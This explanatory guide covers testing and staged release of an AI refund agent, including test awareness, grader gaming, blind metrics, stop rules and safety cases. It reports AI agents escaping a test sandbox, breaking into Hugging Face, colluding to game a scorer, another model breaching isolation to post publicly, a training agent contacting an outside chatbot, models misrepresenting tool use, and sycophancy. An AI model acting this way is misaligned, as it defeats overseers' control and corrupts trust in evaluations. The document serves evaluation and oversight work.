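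A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 behaves as its developers intend, its written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. These figures don't show how far the test scores were wrong, because a model can notice a test and still behave as usual.

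To check whether its test tasks look real, the shop can mix test transcripts with real ones and ask an LLM to tell them apart. If the LLM succeeds, the reasons it gives will show what to change, such as simulated customers who never make a typing mistake. The team can then run the same tasks with and without that clue. If the agent behaves differently, the score from the original tasks is unreliable.

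Agents can also raise their scores by exploiting how a test is marked. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them.

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

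Their report, published in August, concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Much of the message board discussion was about getting the automated scorer to pass challenges that were supposed to be impossible. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra says that the agents kept working on the scoring system even after they had found the answers.

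A high score on such a test may show how well the agents understood the scorer, but little about the skill the test was meant to measure. The results were also not independent, because agents that were supposed to work alone had shared what they learned. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so the case can't show how often agents in finished products behave this way.

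Impossible tasks help detect false passes, because no agent can pass one honestly. The shop could include a few in which the test payment provider rejects every refund but the grader requires a completed one. The agent should report the problem and hand the case to staff, and this grader will mark that as a failure. If the grader records a pass, either the grader is broken or the agent has found a way around it, and the team should distrust the other passes until it knows which.

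### Measures that miss the failure

A score can stay high while the system gets worse, even without any cheating. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a measure blind to a failure if its values look the same whether or not the failure is happening, and no other measure in use reveals it. Sometimes a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, as in the re-indexing incident described earlier. In other cases, no available signal would reveal the failure, and the team needs a new source of evidence, such as people's judgements.

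Bajaj classified 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a review or a complaint. This is close to Paul and Nandy's 51%, but Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer reviewed a sample of 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but checked only the type of failure.

For example, Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of its output fell 6.5-fold. Bajaj describes this as empirical data, but it comes from a simulation in Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026). Pandey deliberately held accuracy flat and generated 100 outputs for each of five simulated weeks, drawing them from 20 categories at first, then eight, then three.

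The example illustrates how a measure can miss a failure, but it isn't evidence that this happened in a working product. Pandey does describe a real recommendation system that became repetitive for a week or two while its standard measures looked normal, but gives no detailed figures.

Pandey's diversity score is the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs:

first week: 20 / 100 = 0.20

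last week: 3 / 100 = 0.03

which is a fall of 6.7 times, slightly more than the published 6.5. Pandey also calculated entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs are spread, and this hardly moved. It was 0.965 in the first week and 0.973 in the fourth, when only eight categories remained. The reason appears to be that the formula compares the spread with the maximum possible for the categories still in use, so eight evenly used categories score as well as twenty. Measured against the original 20 categories, the fourth week would have scored about 0.68 and the last about 0.32. A measure designed to detect the collapse was itself nearly blind to it.

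Fault injection can find such gaps. In the test copy, the team causes each failure on the shop's list and checks which metrics change. Suppose the agent stops asking questions and pays every claim under $50. If the test set contains few small claims that the agent should refuse, the success rate will barely change. But the share of requests that end in a refund will rise sharply, so the team should track the mix of the agent's actions as well as its success rate.

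### Changes after the test

A test result also goes out of date when the developer changes the system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, behaviour known as sycophancy. By OpenAI's account, the automated tests had looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

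The user trial was part of the problem, because people may well prefer flattering replies when they judge them one at a time. The training also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

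Some changes are too small for an ordinary test to notice. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) gives a limit that applies to every grader that sees only outputs, however capable it is. If ε is the average difference between two versions' outputs and the team collects *N* outputs, then

rate of detecting a swap − rate of false alarms ≤ *N* × ε

If somebody replaces the refund agent's model with one that behaves differently in one request in 10,000, 200 tests are unlikely to reveal the change. The replacement can alter the probability of any given test outcome, such as at least one failure, by at most 200 × 0.0001, or two percentage points. The team would do much better to record the exact versions of the model, prompts and policy index that it tested, and have software compare them with the ones in use.

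Customers change too. In the earlier example of weighted scores, a rise in complicated claims took an unchanged agent below the 80% threshold. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more over the life of a single model than between successive models. OpenAI had also adjusted its instructions to the models during those periods, so users were not the only cause. A score from October may poorly predict performance in the weeks after Christmas, when the shop receives many more returns.

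### How well imperfect tests predict

None of this makes testing useless. A biased test can still show which of two versions is better, and the team can make the test more like real use. Williams and colleagues did so by replaying real conversations:

1. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and removed information that identified the users.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
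3. The new model wrote the next reply.
4. An LLM judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and these rates became the forecast.
5. After the release, they measured the same rates in real conversations and compared them with the forecast.

When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content, such as sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in 54%. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right 84% of the time.

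Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than a forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed a lot, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

The worst forecast was for a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then acts as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. If replay had used an exact copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even with the low forecast, replay would have revealed the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

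Replayed conversations also looked much less like tests. Signs that the model had recognised a test were at most 2.6 times as common in them as in real use. But the method covers only one reply at a time and, like any test of practical size, will probably miss very rare failures.

Simulated customers can be useful in the same way. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of a customer-service agent at Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil. The versions' scores in simulation correlated highly with their scores in use, though four versions are very few for a correlation. The bank then used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 combinations of model and settings. In a live trial of the chosen model, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points,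 with no clear change in satisfaction.

Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. The simulated tools never connected to the bank's real systems, so the test could not have caught a fault like the shop's $80 refund. A live trial of the model chosen in simulation can't show how many good models were rejected at that stage.

The Nubank result does not necessarily contradict the medical study, where results with simulated patients predicted almost nothing about results with real ones, because the two studies made different comparisons. Alcobaça and colleagues compared versions of one agent on the same kind of work, so a simulator that was too easy would raise every version's score and could leave their ranking unchanged. Bean and colleagues compared results scenario by scenario, which requires the simulator to go wrong in the same scenarios as people do.

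To test the refund agent on the shop's own history, the team can take last month's opening messages, restore the records to how they stood at the time, and have the agent write its first reply or make its first tool call in the test copy. Later messages are less useful because customers were answering a member of staff, who may have said something different from the agent. The team should write down its forecast before the release and measure the same thing afterwards. If it predicted 84% and the first week's sample gives 76%, the 8-point gap is an estimate of how much its tests overestimate performance, and the team can allow for that when it tests the next version.

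## Deciding whether to release the system, and to how many users

The shop now has a success rate, a count of wrong refunds and some idea of how inaccurate its test results could be. To decide whether to release the agent, it can require the agent to meet each threshold separately, even if the true rate is at the unfavourable end of the interval.

A combined score would be easier to report, but it could hide a severe failure. Suppose the team averaged the success rate with the share of requests that don't end in a wrong refund. An agent exactly at both thresholds would score (80 + 99.9) / 2, or about 90%. An agent that succeeded on 95% of requests and made a wrong refund on the other 5% would score 95% and pass easily, even though it would make 500 wrong refunds a day and the limit is ten.

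| Threshold | Result in 200 trials | Rates still plausible | Unfavourable end | Demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of requests resolved correctly | 168 successes (84%) | 78% to 88% | 78% | No |
| At most 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests (0.1%) | None | 0% to 1.5% | 1.5% | No |

The tests don't support letting the agent pay refunds unattended, although neither result shows that the agent is bad. The best estimate of its performance beats the first threshold, and it made no wrong refunds in 200 trials. But 200 trials can't rule out 150 wrong refunds a day, which would cost $6,000 at $40 each.

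The 78% limit is stricter than the 1.5% limit because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on that side, rather than 5%. Allowing 5% for both would raise the 78% to about 79%, which is still too low.

This rule may be too cautious for mistakes that do little harm. Most unresolved requests will reach a member of staff, so a shop might reasonably accept 84% for the first threshold and save money sooner, provided it decides this before seeing the result. The same leniency is much harder to defend for wrong refunds, where the unfavourable end of the range is 15 times the limit.

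Adding thresholds holds back more good agents. A good agent with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests passes both only 64% of the time. The extra thresholds don't make it easier for a bad agent to get through, because an agent that exceeds one limit still has to pass the test for that limit.

Some failures should block a release even if they occur only once in testing. If the agent reveals another customer's address in a single trial, the team should find out how that record reached the LLM before discussing how often the failure occurs.

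### Four ways to proceed

The shop could run more tests, but it would need another 2,800 clean trials, each on a different request, to get the upper limit for wrong refunds down to 0.1%. Those trials would cost about $14,600 at the invented prices used earlier, $5 to write a task and 20 cents to run it. Even then, the result would apply only to prepared tasks and a simulated payment provider.

The team could give the agent a narrower task. In the earlier set of 1,000 tasks, the agent succeeded on 88% of 400 simple claims, with an interval of about 84% to 91%, so it would clear the first threshold on those alone. But picking the best group after seeing the scores tends to overstate the agent's success rate, so the team should confirm the figure on new tasks. The system would also need a way to identify simple claims, and that step will make mistakes. Staff would handle the other 2,500 requests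 a day, which would take 125 hours at three minutes each. Narrowing the task does little to help the agent meet the second threshold, since 400 trials without a wrong refund would still be consistent with a wrong-refund rate as high as 0.75%.

A refund cap enforced in ordinary code limits the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. To keep 150 wrong refunds a day within the $400 the shop is prepared to lose, the cap would have to be about $2.67, which would rule out nearly every real claim. A cap works better as a backup to other safeguards, and it also needs a limit per customer, or a fraudster will split one large claim into several small ones.

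Finally, a person could approve each refund. If 85% of requests call for one, careful approval at three minutes each would take 425 hours a day, compared with 500 hours for staff to handle every request. Faster approval would save more time but catch fewer wrong refunds. The team can measure the share that staff catch by mixing deliberately wrong refunds into the queue. Staff would have to catch at least 14 in 15 wrong refunds to bring a rate of 1.5% down to 0.1%.

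Approving every refund takes a lot of staff time at full volume but little at 100 requests a day, so the shop can combine approval with a staged release.

### Releasing in stages

In the first stage, the agent receives each live request and records what it would do without acting, while a member of staff deals with the customer. Code then compares the two decisions. If they differed on a fifth of requests, deciding who was right each time would take 100 hours a day, so the team would review a random sample. It should also review some cases where the decisions matched, because the agent and the staff member may both have been wrong.

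This stage affects customers only by passing their messages and order records through one more system. It tests the agent on customers' real wording and the shop's untidy live records. But customers are replying to a person, not to the agent, and no tool calls run, so this stage could not have revealed the $80 payment.

Next, the agent handles 1% of traffic, or 100 requests a day. Staff review every request and must approve any refund before it is paid, which takes about five hours a day. The team scores what the agent proposed, even when staff reject it. After 30 days it has 3,000 cases. If the agent proposed no wrong refunds, the upper limit on the wrong-refund rate is 0.1%, which just meets the threshold. If the success rate stays at 84%, its interval narrows to about 83% to 85%, and the agent meets the success-rate threshold too.

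The 3,000 cases are useful only if software assigns customers to the agent at random. If staff send it the easy cases, the count doesn't measure how it would handle the rest.

Suppose the true rates are at the unfavourable ends of the test results. In the 1% stage, the agent would then mishandle 660 requests in the month and propose 45 wrong refunds. Staff who caught 14 in 15 of those refunds would let three through. If the agent were released to everyone and left unattended, it would mishandle 66,000 requests and make 4,500 wrong refunds. Customers in the 1% stage still bear some risk. A reviewer can correct a wrong refusal the same day, but nobody can take back an address once the agent has disclosed it, and the shop is as responsible for what the agent tells these customers as it would be after a full launch. The shop should tell them that they are dealing with an AI agent and give them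 an easy way to reach a person.

If the month goes well, the shop can remove the approval step for the same 1% before expanding to 10% and beyond. At 10%, reviewing everything would take 50 hours a day, so people read 100 randomly chosen requests while code checks every payment against the order record. Rarer failures also show up at larger stages because the system handles more requests.

Limited use can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company first gave to a limited number of staff under monitoring. The model behaved in ways the pre-deployment tests had missed. In one internal evaluation, it spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment to post a result on a public website. OpenAI had told it to post only to the company's internal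 chat, although the benchmark's rules called for a public post.

OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones the company judged minor. This is modest evidence that the repair worked, because a replayed session doesn't always go wrong in the same way. OpenAI then restored limited access. It had taken the public post down quickly, but other people had already used the method in it.

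### Rules for stopping

The team should write down what will stop each stage before it begins, for the same reason that it fixes its thresholds in advance. The shop's rules might be:

| What reviewers find | What happens |
|---|---|
| One disclosure of another customer's details | Staff take over all requests at once |
| One wrong refund proposed | The stage ends without meeting the threshold, and the count restarts after a repair |
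| Fewer than 73 successes among a day's 100 requests | The team pauses the agent and reads the failures |

An agent whose success rate stays at 84% would break the third rule by chance in about one month in 20, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. The second rule is stricter, and would stop an agent about a quarter of the time even if its rate of wrong refunds were a tenth of the limit. The shop could instead plan from the start for 4,700 cases and allow one wrong refund. That would take 47 days, and the same agent would pass 92% of the time.

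The usefulness of a stop rule also depends on how quickly somebody acts on it. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. In that time, the refund agent would handle about 1,000 requests at full volume and about ten at 1% of that volume. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

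The shop should try its own off switch in the test copy. It can turn the agent off halfway through a refund, then check that staff who take over the case don't pay the customer again.

### What to retest after a change

The regression tests run after every change, but some changes call for more.

| What changes | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model | All end-to-end tasks, repeated trials, attacks and the confidence cut-off, with a fresh sample to validate the judge |
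| Prompt | All end-to-end tasks, including those the new wording wasn't meant to affect |
| Policy index | Retrieval tests with real queries, tasks with missing evidence, and every task whose correct answer depends on a changed page |
| Tool | Direct tests of the tool, injected delays and errors, checks for duplicate payments, and every task that uses it |

Teams often make prompt changes that look harmless. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a January 2026 technical report by Daniel Commey, tested whether general advice in a prompt helps on different kinds of task. Commey gave two small models three kinds of task, with 30 cases of each: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about form. Each model ran every case once with each of five prompts. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check for two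 of the three kinds of task. It omits one prompt, a short wrapper around the basic one, which made little difference.

| Prompt | Llama 3, extraction | Llama 3, cited answers | Qwen 2.5, extraction | Qwen 2.5, cited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 19 | 4 | 26 |
| Generic rules added to the request | 2 | 22 | 22 | 9 |
| Fuller standing instructions | 28 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Guidance written to respect each task's format and sources | 29 | 16 | 25 | 21 |

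The same generic rules raised Qwen 2.5's score on extraction from 4 to 22 but lowered its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. Llama 3 got slightly better at cited answers with those rules, so a team could not have predicted Qwen's drop from Llama's results. A team that looked only at the overall score could also have missed a loss. With the fuller instructions, Qwen's total across all three kinds of task rose from 50 to 65 out of 90, while its score on cited answers fell from 26 to 16.

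The drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, but Llama's drop from 19 to 16 could easily be. The checks looked for citation marks and expected words, so some answers that failed may have been correct. The basic prompt was also a weak starting point for extraction, because the models often wrapped the data in other text. Larger models may react less strongly. The experiment still shows why a shop that adds "always be helpful and complete" to its agent's prompt should rerun the tasks its agent should refuse.

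The 30-day count is harder to repeat, and a shop that rewrote its prompt every week would never finish one. The shop can group its changes into a monthly release and try the new version on 1% of traffic while the old version handles the rest. It can also rely more on fixed limits in the refund tool, because these stay in place when the prompt or model changes.

### Safety cases and outside review

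Developers of the most capable models face the same decision with more at stake. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, use by the company's own staff and release to the public. Before each step, a safety review must assess both the model and the safeguards around it, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Moving to staff use is already a large step, because the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's code. Before a public release, OpenAI re-examines the alerts from staff use, and outsiders test the most capable models. According to an earlier account of OpenAI's internal reviews, reviewers can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

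OpenAI is also adopting *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for those industries.

The refund agent's safety case would start with the claim that the agent makes at most 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests. It would then list the evidence for that claim, such as the tool's fixed limits and the 3,000 reviewed cases, and the assumptions, such as that next month's customers will resemble last month's. A reader can challenge each piece separately. For example, somebody who remembers the $80 payment would ask whether the evidence covers refunds that staff make by bank transfer.

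Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in a similar way. Its section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend) makes eight numbered claims and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

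They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. The shop could be misled in the same way if it counted only the wrong refunds that reached customers during its trial. A month without any might mean that staff had caught the agent's mistakes, which would be a reason to keep the approval step.

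Outside reviewers also depend on what the company lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

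METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic, to protect commercial secrets, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives little warning if informed people can't agree whether a system has crossed it.

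Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing while companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Outsiders are at least gaining more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess the company's models and safeguards on site.

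The shop has an easier job because anyone with the payment records can check a claim about wrong refunds. It can ask someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch to check, and let that person choose which transcripts to read.
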